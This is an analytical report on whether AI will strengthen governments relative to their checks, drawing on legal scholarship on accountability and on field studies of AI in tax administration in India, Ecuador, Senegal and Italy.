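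The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a related argument about the American presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a 2025 lecture. In a passage that DiNapoli (2026) quotes, he writes that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". A president cannot read every file or supervise every official. An AI system that applied the president's preferences to decisions in every agency would remove much of that constraint.

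The calculation probably exaggerates how much protection officials offer today. Officials follow their colleagues, and a government that plans to break the law picks loyal people first, so 200 officials may offer no more protection than a much smaller number acting independently. Automation also reduces this protection only if it replaces people who understand what an order is for, rather than clerks who don't. The mechanism would be less plausible if unlawful orders in heavily automated agencies still failed or became public as often as before, perhaps because the engineers who maintain the software leaked them.

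### Discretion moves from the caseworker to the designer

Bovens and another Dutch scholar, Stavros Zouridis, described this shift in 2002. In a *street-level* bureaucracy, a caseworker meets the applicant and judges the case. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, the caseworker enters the facts into a computer, which heavily influences the decision. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, software decides routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design it, manage it or answer the public's questions. The Netherlands already handled speeding fines this way, with cameras recording the cars and computers issuing the fines.

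Someone still has to decide what counts as income and how large a mismatch triggers a letter. In a system-level bureaucracy, a designer decides this once for everybody, perhaps without thinking of it as a legal decision. A claimant appeals against the result, so the tribunal sees one refusal and may never learn about the choice behind it.

American tax audits show how much can depend on a design choice. The tax authority's software opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. Bullock and colleagues think this partly explains why claimants face a high audit rate, which falls disproportionately on Black single mothers and can do so without any auditor intending it. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly applied one faulty method of averaging income to people across the country.

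Language models can consider circumstances that fixed rules ignore, and Bullock and colleagues hope this will make automated audits fairer. But whoever writes the model's instructions can still change overnight how it treats every case.

The shift to system-level bureaucracy weakens accountability only if the designer's choices escape review. A central rule is in some ways easier to correct than the habits of a thousand caseworkers. If courts and legislatures fixed bad design choices faster than they used to fix bad local practices, the shift would strengthen accountability.

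### Governments deploy in months, while laws and lawsuits take years

In April 2025 the White House budget office told every federal agency to speed up its use of AI. A year later the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, with 1,818 deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Major legislation and contested lawsuits often take longer than a year. By the time they produce a result, the agency may have dismissed the staff who did the work by hand, so the government may struggle to return to the old process even if it loses in court.

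New laws may also favour the executive. In the abstract of a paper published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Rozenshtein predicts that AI-related crises will lead to broad emergency powers for the president.

Critics usually cite the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk unofficially led. In *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe how the Trump administration and DOGE ignored or avoided transparency and privacy requirements within about six months. The administration also fired independent inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. DOGE planned to use an AI tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, far more than courts could examine one by one.

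But Schneier and Sanders also found few examples of successful automation and little money saved, and they blame the aims of the people in charge more than the technology. A president can weaken oversight without AI, for example by firing an inspector general.

The inventory is weak evidence too, because it counts a translation tool the same as a system that stops payments. This mechanism matters only if agencies quickly deploy systems with power over people and courts cannot pause them. American judges can sometimes block a policy within days while a case continues, and a legislature can require approval before a system goes live. The best evidence against the mechanism would be an oversight lag that shrank while agencies were deploying AI rapidly.

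### Corrupt and biased officials

Officials who are free to refuse an unlawful order are also free to take bribes or treat people unfairly. For decades, county registrars in the American South used their discretion to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll. Claimants who have dealt with a hostile caseworker may well prefer software, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and better public services.

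The best reply to the claim that automation is safer is that it concentrates the harm. Suppose 1,000 officials each handle 1,000 cases a year, and 20 of them are corrupt. They can wrong at most 20,000 people a year, and the other 980 officials can report them. Now suppose one system handles all million cases, and each year there is a 1-in-50 chance that its controllers use it unlawfully against everyone. The expected number of victims is still 20,000 a year, but they come a million at a time, and the officials who might have reported the misuse are gone. Uncorrupted software doesn't remove this danger, which comes from the people who control it. The example doesn't show that caseworkers are better overall, because that depends on how likely misuse from the top is, and the 1-in-50 figure is invented.

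A government might instead automate routine judgement with AI systems that can still refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers make their AI systems follow the law, and that they include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a stronger safeguard than officials who each object 1% of the time. But a government could pressure the supplier to drop these rules, or train its own model. The model would also have to recognise an unlawful order, and an instruction to recover debts by a doubtful method looks much like any other.

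## The view that AI can strengthen both government and oversight

Courts, legislators and claimants can use AI, just as governments can, and software can leave a better record of how it reached a result than an official's private judgement does. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), argues on these grounds that AI could make American government both more capable and more accountable. His plan is a proposal for legal reform, so there are no results yet to judge it by.

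### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo starts from a dilemma he calls the *capability-accountability trap*. New technologies create problems that only experts can handle, so governments set up expert agencies. Judges, legislators and voters mostly lack that expertise, and the more sophisticated an agency becomes, the less they can tell whether it is acting lawfully and in the public interest. During a technical dispute over air pollution at the Supreme Court in 1984, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." But if an agency is simplified until judges, legislators and voters can follow its work, it may no longer be able to do that work.

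In this account, greater capability damages accountability only by making government less scrutable. If outsiders could easily understand complicated decisions, an agency could become more expert without escaping their control. Caputo divides scrutability into two parts. *Decisional scrutability* is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision, and *responsibility scrutability* is whether they can tell who made it. When a named official signs a benefit refusal because of an unexplained score, outsiders can tell who made the decision but not why. Neither kind of scrutability is enough for accountability, since people may understand exactly what a minister did and still have no way to punish it.

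American courts have coped with technical decisions mainly by checking procedure. A judge who cannot assess a pollution model can still check that the agency gave reasons and answered objections. Each new procedural requirement was defensible, but together they made government slow and hard to follow, a burden that Caputo calls the "scrutability tax". The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it introduced the rule with a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a concise statement. Companies with good lawyers can use these procedures to protect their interests more easily than children with asthma, who generally cannot use them at all.

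### Whether the American state is racing ahead

Caputo sees government capability and accountability eroding together in the United States. Bullock and colleagues fear a state that becomes too powerful for society to restrain, but he thinks that is the wrong picture of the country. The federal workforce is smaller relative to the population than it was in the 1960s. The federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, and its own auditors still find that projects fail too often. During the pandemic, unemployment systems crashed and officials scrambled to find people who could program in COBOL, a language from the 1950s.

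Caputo reads recent Supreme Court decisions as attempts to restore accountability by making government simpler. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), it struck down the rule that a president needs a good reason to dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which ended the independence of most such agencies. Voters now know whom to blame, but they are no better able to understand particular decisions. Caputo agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to oversee, but he rejects its remedy because technical questions remain just as technical when people with less expertise decide them.

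The claim that government capability is eroding is only partly convincing. The evidence of erosion is strongest for writing rules and building computer systems. A government that needs three years to change a pollution limit may still be able to stop someone's benefit in an afternoon. Headcount is a weak measure when software is taking over work that people used to do, and agencies class 445 of the uses in the federal AI inventory as high-impact. Government may therefore be getting faster at acting on individuals even as it gets slower at making rules.

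### What cheaper understanding would allow

Earlier office technology produced more records, which people then had to read. AI can do some of that reading. A congressional aide could ask AI which assumption most affects an agency's cost estimate and how the estimate changes under a different one. Someone whose disability claim is denied could get a letter explaining which evidence was missing, instead of a standard paragraph. Caputo expects the largest gains in high-volume decisions with fairly fixed criteria, such as those on benefits and permits. He worries most about disputes over values, where a model's output could make a political choice look like a technical one.

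He also expects each court ruling to achieve more, because an order to fix a shared model changes every decision the model makes from then on.

### One model under three new rules

Suppose a federal agency that pays housing benefit buys a model that scores each claim's risk of error from 0 to 100. When a claim scores above 70, the agency holds the payment while an investigator reviews the claim. Caputo's three proposals would apply at different points in the model's life.

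Before relying on the model, the agency would have to write a *Model and System Dossier*. This would become part of the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that a court reviews when someone challenges an agency's action. It would cover:

- the purpose of the model, the data behind it and the official responsible for it;
- its error rates, including any differences between groups of claimants;
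- attempts to make it fail, and plans for noticing if it gets worse;
- a log of every change, and any information that the vendor refuses to disclose.

The dossier would also have to describe what the investigators do in practice. If they never release a payment against the model's advice, the score is in effect the decision. The agency would have to explain why it set the cut-off at 70, since a lower one catches more errors but delays more honest claimants. Software that only sorts the post would need much less paperwork.

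A year later the vendor retrains the model. It still flags 8% of claims, but it now relies heavily on how often people have moved house rather than on gaps in their pay records. Among claimants under 25, who make a fifth of all claims, the share flagged doubles from 6% to 12%. For everyone else it falls from 8.5% to 7%. Young people now face a different rule in practice, without any change to the regulations.

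The *material-model-change trigger* is meant to catch this. It covers updates that change the outcomes, the factors that drive them, the effects on different groups, or the model's basic design. Here, checking outcomes alone would not reveal the problem, but checking the driving factors and the effects on different groups would. The agency would then have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. Caputo describes this as lighter than the full process of publishing a draft rule and answering comments. But he also says an update that materially alters the standard in use amends the rule itself, so the ordinary process for amending rules should apply. Courts would probably need several years of cases to settle which updates require which process.

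If a group of young claimants sued, judges applying *deference to audit* would ask whether the agency had kept up the dossier, tested and monitored the model, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the required standard. They would not try to work out whether the scores were right. If the agency had done all this, they would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. The claimants could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a failure to compare error rates by age after the update, but not by complaining that algorithms in general are untrustworthy. An agency that had skipped the audit would lose the presumption and face more sceptical judges.

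If the claimants won, Caputo would often prefer the court to send the matter back to the agency or order a narrow fix, because cancelling every decision the model had influenced could leave millions of people waiting for new ones. He accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the model systematically denied benefits to people who qualified.

### Questioning a model and questioning an official

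If caseworkers had chosen which claims to hold, the claimants' lawyers could have asked them why, but the caseworkers might have lied or not known. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which is mainly about hiring, argues that this makes discrimination by people very hard to prove, and that a model can be much easier to examine.

Their argument doesn't depend on anyone reading the code, which will not show what a trained model does. Someone has to run it. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the *trainer*, the program that learns from past cases, from the *screener*, the resulting model that scores new ones. People choose what outcome the trainer should predict, what information it may use, and how and on which past cases it learns. Lawyers can question each of these choices, and an expert can then experiment in ways that would be impossible with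 an official:

- Score a claim again with one fact changed, such as an age of 45 instead of 22.
- Train a rival model on the same data for the same outcome. If it predicts much better, the original builders were careless or hid something.
- Give the trainer invented data in which young claimants make fewer errors than older ones. If the resulting screener still flags them more often, something is wrong with the trainer.

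The first experiment can be misleading because a model that never receives a claimant's age may still infer it from how often the person has moved. Changing the age alone would then show no effect, so the expert also needs to compare results across whole groups of claimants.

Rerunning a model cannot supply facts missing from its data. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the *selective labels problem*. Similarly, a benefit agency knows the true error rate only for claims that somebody investigated. A rival model trained on the same records will therefore reproduce the investigators' habits.

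Statistical tests can also reveal unequal treatment in human decisions. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a method that looks for unjustified gaps between similarly qualified people, whatever the decision-maker intended. It works on both human and algorithmic decisions, so a court may not need a model to learn that a department treats one group worse. With a model, however, an expert can also trace the gap to a particular choice and test what would have happened in a single case.

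Kleinberg and colleagues limit their claim to screening algorithms that predict a defined outcome. A language-model agent that drafts refusals is harder to examine because it may have no single outcome for a lawyer to question and can produce different letters from the same file. An expert could run it a thousand times and count the refusals, but only if the agency or the vendor had kept that version of the model and its exact instructions.

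### Records, access and standing

A claimant can use these advantages only if someone has kept the training data and the model, and if a court or regulator can make the owner hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that neither happens automatically, and warn that without rules requiring both, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Chicago Booth's summary of their work adds that storage can be expensive and that companies will be reluctant to reveal how their products work. That reluctance is a particular problem for public agencies, which often buy models they could not build themselves.

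The claimant also needs *standing*, the right to bring the case. In American federal courts this generally means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

A dispute over cancelled humanities grants shows what can happen when all three conditions hold. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* reports that the association and its fellow plaintiffs asked for judgment in March 2026, relying on sworn interviews and on records obtained through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. DOGE staff had described using ChatGPT and keywords about diversity, equity and inclusion to make cuts. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), the judge found in May that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics.

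This case supports the claim that courts can examine criteria that officials applied with AI. It supports less strongly the claim that models are easier to question than people, because the plaintiffs questioned the people as well. The plaintiffs also had a cancelled grant to complain about, whereas a housing-benefit claimant whose payment arrives six weeks late may never find out that a score caused the delay.

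### Whether anyone will look

Access can also be useless to the people who get it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a system can be technically transparent and still incomprehensible to its regulator, and that an agency can disclose a system's logic without letting anyone verify it. Caputo's partial answer is to guarantee audit rights in contracts and let courts order vendors to show confidential material to a challenger's experts. But someone must first bring a case and pay the experts, and by his own account of American rule-making, well-funded companies are the most likely to do that. He also concedes that AI cannot make Congress oversee an agency if its members don't want to.

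An agency may also audit itself leniently. Caputo regards internal audit as necessary but insufficient, and would add the Government Accountability Office (GAO), inspectors general and a central reviewer for high-impact systems, perhaps in the White House budget office. Of these, only the GAO works for Congress. A president who can fire inspectors general and direct the budget office has influence over most of the people who would certify the government's models. The safeguard is much stronger if Congress or the courts set the audit standard. Caputo allows for this, but would also let them delegate the task to the executive. The retrained housing model might well pass a standard that measured only overall accuracy.

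The proposal could also just add more procedure, an objection Caputo takes seriously. He says his plan works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what it covers. If audit costs rise in proportion to the complexity of the models, he says, the dossier is another layer of paperwork.

A large number of decisions need not be a problem. A $2 million audit costs $2 a claim for a million claims and 40 cents a claim for five million. Frequent updates are more worrying. Monthly audits would cost $24 million a year, or $4.80 a claim even with five million claims a year. The trigger would exempt minor updates, but somebody has to test each update to see whether it is minor. Caputo hopes that AI will do much of this checking cheaply. He also hopes that researchers will eventually be able to verify a model's aims and reasoning directly, which would let courts drop some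 procedures, though he calls this speculative.

Overseers who rely on AI may repeat the agency's mistakes. Suppose the agency's tool and the tribunal's checking tool each overlook a vital document in 5% of 100,000 files. If the errors are independent, both tools miss the document in about 250 files. If both run on the same model and fail on the same files, they miss it in 5,000. To guard against invented explanations, Caputo proposes making the software cite the record, checking the citations, and testing the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. He adds that human officials make more false statements than people expect. Checking citations catches references to documents that don't exist, but it won't reveal a document that both tools missed. A tribunal could reduce that risk by using a different company's model and having a person read some of the files in full.

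## The view that governments will gain little or lose ground

Some people fear that AI will free governments from their checks, while others, like Caputo, hope it will strengthen the checks too. Both groups assume that AI can make governments much more capable. Fukuyama doubts this. He thinks governments are held back mostly by a lack of agreement and authority, so more intelligence won't help them much. Bullock and colleagues, who also fear despotism, raise the possibility that companies and citizens will adopt AI faster than government agencies do, and that the state will lose authority over them.

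### Why cities lack clean water

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), Fukuyama recalls a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company predicted that AGI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. He replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, and unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation. Business owners object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these problems, he writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

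Fukuyama returned to the example in March 2026, in *What AI Hypists Miss*. In the opening, reproduced in the blog post *Friday 27 March, 2026*, he says that for a decade he has taught cases on why Hyderabad and Dhaka struggle to supply water. International development institutions have been willing to pay, so the problem is not simply a lack of money. According to an unofficial summary, Orange Pill Wiki's *The Three Circles of Policy*, he divides policy work into identifying a problem, finding the best solution and implementing it, and argues that AI speeds up only the first two.

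Fukuyama's argument allows for powerful AI. He says he can't judge whether superintelligence is possible, but assumes for the sake of argument that it is. Rapid progress in AI therefore does little to refute him.

But he treats the obstacles as fixed, and some may not be. Some people can block a project because the law gives them a say, and others because the government needs their work. A union of meter readers and billing clerks loses much of its power once software reads the meters and sends the bills. AI could remove the second kind of veto without persuading anyone, which is a small version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for citizens in general. It would do much less about the water mafias, or about residents who vote out a mayor for raising their bills.

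### Rule by veto

In wealthy countries, the obstacles are less violent. Fukuyama, in *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, calls the American version *vetocracy*, or rule by veto. Since the 1960s, companies, unions, homeowners and non-profits have gained the power to stop government actions they dislike. Fukuyama blames both the right, which distrusts "unelected bureaucrats", and the left, whose idealistic young lawyers began suing the government instead of joining it.

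His first example is federal purchasing, where hundreds of pages of rules cover everything from office furniture to fighter jets, and losing bidders can appeal. People who think an agency paid too little attention to their comments on a new regulation can sue. Private citizens can also sue to enforce many environmental laws. Progressives who want to cut carbon emissions have supported procedures that now delay the power lines that clean energy needs.

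Suppose ten groups can each block a project, and each independently lets it through 90% of the time. The project then goes ahead only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Removing five of the vetoes raises the chance to 59%, while a better plan helps only if it makes at least one group more likely to approve. For the same reason, an unlawful order is less likely to be carried out if it needs the cooperation of 200 officials rather than ten, so a government that removes vetoes to build faster may also lose protection against abuse. AI could reduce the work in each step, for example by drafting tender documents, but opponents can also use it to write thousands of objections.

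Fukuyama wants to remove many veto points and give authority back to officials. He also wants new ways of holding those officials to account, but he does not describe them. He thinks politicians already control officials closely, and CDDRL reports that his work with Katherine Bersch identifies five existing tools for this, including appointment and removal. These tools make officials answer to politicians, but they don't help a citizen whom those politicians want to harm.

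Vetocracy may not last, either. In *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy* (Bauer, 2026), an interview from October, Fukuyama suggests that the years after Trump may bring civil-service and permitting reforms that were previously out of reach. If he is right, the vetoes that now limit what AI can do for government could disappear while AI is improving. His doubts about AI would then apply less to the United States, and there would be more reason to fear an unchecked state there.

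### A long decline

In *The Secular Decline of the American State* (2025), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman says he thinks the American state has been weakening for decades. He uses "secular" as economists do, to mean a long-term trend rather than a cycle or the work of one president. His baseline is roughly the period of the moon landings, 1969 to 1972. He judges the state by whether it can act according to reason and law, deliver services, restrain private wrongdoing, and reform itself as conditions change.

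Sitaraman lists fifteen causes of decline, one of which is that building takes longer than breaking. A government can dismiss its experts quickly, but it can't quickly hire replacements with decades of experience. A department that replaces its experienced staff with an AI model that turns out not to work may therefore need years to recover.

Another cause is what Sitaraman calls a Red Queen effect. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term for a race between state and society, but Sitaraman means that the state must keep growing just to keep up with a changing society. The American state has not done so and, like Caputo, Sitaraman notes that the federal workforce has not kept pace with the population. Technology platforms have also become a major industry with no dedicated regulator. A regulator that works 20% faster with AI would still fall behind if the companies it regulates worked twice as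 fast.

Presidents and members of Congress also have little reason to invest in administration, because voters care more about issues such as the economy. Even if AI is cheap and capable, someone has to reorganise the agency around it. The historian Philip Zelikow, quoted in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, describes the path from an invention to its benefits as "long, contingent, frequently botched".

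Sitaraman argues that his list of causes is long enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks the decline is temporary. But the list doesn't show how large the decline is. His evidence also comes from the United States, and he calls the American state comparatively weak. Denmark or Singapore might put the same software to use much sooner.

### When companies and citizens move faster

Acemoglu and Robinson call a weak state an *absent Leviathan*, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could produce one if it spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments. Organisations that coordinate thousands of AI agents might outcompete traditional hierarchies. Agents might also negotiate noise or pollution disputes directly between the parties, reducing the need for a regulator. More dangerously, people could use AGI to manipulate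 elections or coordinate insurgencies.

Governments could also find it harder to see what people are doing. Bullock and colleagues expect billions of AI agents, acting for their users, to produce so much activity that governments struggle to follow it, even if nobody is trying to hide. Earlier technologies both helped and hindered government monitoring. Electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while Bitcoin gave money launderers new options even though it records every transaction publicly.

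A government could gradually lose authority without any insurgency. In a hypothetical example, a tax office queries 10,000 small firms a year. An adviser charges $2,000 to contest a query, so only 500 firms do so and the rest pay. If an AI agent can write an equally good reply for $20, perhaps 5,000 firms will contest, and the same staff will have ten times as many disputes to settle. However, some of these firms were right all along, so the office should never have had some of the power it loses.

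Acemoglu and Robinson's model also allows for this outcome. Both sides have the same costs in the earlier numerical example, so a boost to society works the same way as a boost to the state. If society starts at 0.6 and the state at 0.3, a sudden gain of 0.3 for society eventually reduces the state to nothing. If the two start near balance, both still reach the maximum.

There is little evidence that governments are falling behind in this way. The American federal inventory of AI uses, though a crude measure, grew from over 1,000 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2026. Companies have trouble adopting AI too, and a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* expects significant friction in companies as well as in governments and armies. For the state to lose authority, friction has to be worse in government than in companies, and stay worse long enough that people stop relying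 on the state.

### Buying capacity from AI companies

Governments can buy AI that they can't build themselves. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published in May 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, describes Britain's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services. The British government builds many of its tools itself, but one of them, Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations, runs on an OpenAI model. Officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than procurement. Privacy International worries that governments are becoming customers and partners of the companies they should be regulating, and compares this to governments' past support for oil, coal and tobacco.

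Buying a model lets a department do more in the short run. Whether it makes the state stronger depends on whether the department could replace the supplier and whether its own staff can still tell good work from bad. Sitaraman calls contractors "no substitute" for public employees, because outsourcing has sometimes cost more, delivered worse services and, according to some scholars, reduced the state's own expertise. If a benefit office's forms, staff training and case records all depended on one company's model, the state would have more power over claimants but less over the company. The office would find it hard to switch suppliers, and its ministers might hesitate to support a large fine against the company.

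A supplier can also restrain a government, for example by refusing to let it use a model for domestic surveillance. A refusal matters less if the government can buy from another supplier. According to Privacy International, the Pentagon has offered $200 million contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Competition between suppliers therefore has both advantages and drawbacks. With several similar models on the market, a government can punish or drop a company that misbehaves, but it can also drop a company that refuses an abusive request. With only one supplier, the government would find it much harder to get around a refusal, but also much harder to resist a price rise or a demand for lighter regulation. Neither arrangement replaces a court or legislature, because a company's refusal depends on its own judgement and its contract. The public can't vote the company out, and a claimant usually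 can't appeal to it.

### Slow to build, quick to punish

The main weakness in the case for expecting little from AI is that a government that can't build a railway may still be very good at stopping someone's benefit payments. A railway needs money, land and many people's agreement before work starts, while an office may need only a letter to stop a payment. The vetoes that Fukuyama describes mostly come before a government acts, but a claimant's remedies mostly come afterwards.

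Suppose a water system takes ten years to complete, with one year for engineering and analysis and nine for negotiation, lawsuits, fundraising and construction. An AI system that did the engineering and analysis instantly would save 10% of the time. A debt letter might take an official 30 minutes, 28 to compare records and draft it and two to sign off. If the AI system did the comparing and drafting instantly, the same staff could send fifteen times as many letters. A government could therefore gain very little capacity on average and still gain a dangerous amount in debt collection.

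Surveillance can also bypass the vetoes. In a conversation that Mounk published, one speaker explains that the American government can often buy data about people from commercial vendors, and that analysing it doesn't count as surveillance under the relevant national-security laws. The government used to need a data scientist or intelligence analyst to make sense of the data, but frontier AI removes that need.

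Sitaraman's own categories allow for a state that delivers less and obeys the law less but still has great power over individuals. One future he considers is crony capitalism, in which personal ties to the ruler replace impartial rules. Such a state might be classed as weak, but it could still use its power against its opponents.

Coercion isn't always quick, though. The Indian tax department was slow to act on the cases its fraud model flagged. Governments can act fastest against people whose money they already handle, such as benefit claimants and taxpayers due a refund. American software already audits low-paid workers automatically, and Bullock and colleagues hope that more capable AI will also be able to audit the complicated returns of the rich. Until it can, a weak state with good software is likely to be toughest on the people least able to challenge its decisions.

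### Points in dispute

Several factual questions divide those who fear an unchecked state, those who expect AI to strengthen oversight too, and those who expect governments to gain little or lose ground. How much does AI add to what governments can do, and does it add as much to building and delivering services as to audits, policing and debt collection? Does the extra capacity weaken political limits on rulers by letting them manage without people who might refuse or protest? How long do courts, auditors and legislatures take to stop an unlawful practice once software applies it to thousands of people? Did they catch up after earlier expansions of state power, and how much harm came first? Which checks can grow with the number of decisions, rather than examining a shrinking share of them?

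## What AI has added to tax and welfare administration

Tax offices are a good place to test how much AI adds to what governments can do, because they record whom they audited and how much they collected. *Intelligent taxation and AI*, an article from the International Growth Centre, a research centre in London, draws on a survey of Commonwealth tax authorities. By the end of 2025, 80% had deployed AI-based processes or were close to doing so. In a companion article, *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?*, half the respondents said they used AI to detect fraud.

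An agency can have a tool without being able to do more, and people often confuse three quantities when judging what the tool has added. *Prediction accuracy* is how often the tool is right about a case, such as whether a firm really exists. *Results* are the money the agency collects or the errors it prevents, compared with what would have happened without the tool. *Lasting capacity* is what the agency can still do some years later, after the researchers have left and taxpayers have adapted.

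A tool can improve accuracy without improving results. Suppose a new model finds 800 real tax evaders a year where the old method found 400, but the tax office has enough staff to pursue only 200. If the evaders all owe about the same amount, revenue doesn't change.

### Fictitious firms in India

Value-added tax (VAT) is vulnerable to firms that exist only on paper. A business hands over the VAT it charged its customers, minus the VAT it paid its suppliers. At a rate of 10%, a business with $1 million in sales and no purchases owes $100,000. If it gets a fake invoice for $600,000 of goods, it can claim a credit of $60,000 and pay only $40,000. The paper firm that issued the invoice never pays its own $60,000 and has disappeared by the time anyone looks for it. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) cite press estimates of about $300 million in losses in Delhi alone, but say the true extent is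 largely unknown.

Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state to identify fake firms. The model was accurate on past data and in the field, where inspectors visited firms it had flagged and confirmed that many did not exist.

The researchers had also kept a randomly chosen group of firms off the inspection list. Compared with that group, the inspected firms showed no significant increase in cancelled registrations or in tax recovered. This is disappointing, given that the model was right about the firms, but it doesn't prove that the inspections achieved nothing, since a modest effect can be too small to distinguish from chance.

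The estimated effect of inspections depends heavily on the comparison group. In a made-up example, inspectors visit 100 flagged firms and find that 70 don't exist, and the department later cancels 45 registrations. If it also cancels the registrations of 42 out of every 100 firms that nobody visited, perhaps because they stopped filing returns, the visits account for only three of the 45 cancellations.

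Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The first is difficulty fitting the model into the department's existing systems. According to the International Growth Centre, workflow problems and a shortage of resources limited how far auditors followed up the model's flags. The second is selection bias, which can arise from the selective labels problem. In the Delhi VAT returns that *Who's bogus?* (2018) covers, the firms the department had not caught could be bogus or genuine. A model trained on such records may be best at finding firms the department would have caught anyway.

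The International Growth Centre adds that the model learned from proxies that only loosely match violations the department can legally act on. An empty office at the registered address is suspicious, but a tax official may need more evidence to cancel a registration and defend the decision on appeal. The Centre also reports that similar tools in India raised auditors' hit rate by 15 percentage points, though this could easily happen without any gain in revenue.

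Ecuador had more success by pursuing the firms that bought the fake invoices, which, unlike the paper firms, had real businesses and money to lose. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022) found that this approach recovered substantial tax. The International Growth Centre puts the back payments at $20.6 million within three months, an increase of 81%. One of the Centre's two articles credits machine learning with identifying the fake firms, while the other credits the tax authority and treats AI as a possible improvement. Ecuador is therefore better evidence about whom to pursue than about AI. Still, a department that can identify fake firms accurately may collect more by writing to their customers than by pursuing the fake firms themselves.

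### Inspectors against a formula in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared software with tax inspectors across Senegal's whole national audit programme. Inspectors chose half of the year's audits, and an algorithm, which was a transparent scoring formula rather than a trained model, chose the other half. For desk audits, which officials carry out from the paperwork, an earlier paper, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), describes a split of 45% for inspectors, 45% for the algorithm and 10% at random. The audit records listed in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) cover 2018 to 2020.

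Audits that the algorithm chose were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits that inspectors chose, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The corruption finding suggests that taking discretion away from officials may not by itself make them more honest. An inspector who no longer chooses whom to audit can still negotiate with the firm during the audit.

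The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the abstract, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, nearly twice the current figure. A World Bank team has since confirmed that the code reproduces the published results. This supports the calculations but doesn't show that another year's audits would produce the same gap.

The International Growth Centre considers implementation the main bottleneck, because officials carried out fewer of the audits on the algorithm's list. But this probably explains only part of the algorithm's shortfall. If inspectors completed 80% of the audits they chose and 63% of the algorithm's, and every audit found the same amount, the algorithm's list would find about 21% less than theirs. For the shortfall to reach 47%, the algorithm's completed audits must also have found less on average.

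Bachas and colleagues point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data as reasons why the inspectors outperformed the algorithm. An inspector may know that a warehouse is always busy although its owner declares hardly any sales, but the tax return shows only the declared sales. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. However, the comparison may slightly understate how well the algorithm selected cases, because inspectors may have recognised the cases they had picked and worked harder on them.

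A second Senegalese experiment, on property tax, had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that algorithms assessed property more accurately than officials using their own judgement, and shared the tax out more fairly. The officials did worse mainly because they knew too little, not because they colluded with owners. When the amount owed was the same, taxpayers did not care whether an algorithm had set it.

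The nature of the two tasks probably explains much of the difference. Owners can do little to hide the size or location of a house, but tax evaders try to keep the relevant facts out of the records that the algorithm uses. Neither experiment therefore supports a general conclusion about algorithms and bureaucrats in poorer countries.

### Better audits in Italy

Italy's tax authority has far more data. *Refining public policies with machine learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, used the tax returns of all the country's sole proprietors and records of past audits. It estimated what would have happened if the authority had replaced the least promising 10% of its audits with the same number chosen by the paper's algorithm. Detected evasion would have risen by as much as 39%, and the evaded tax that people paid back by 29%.

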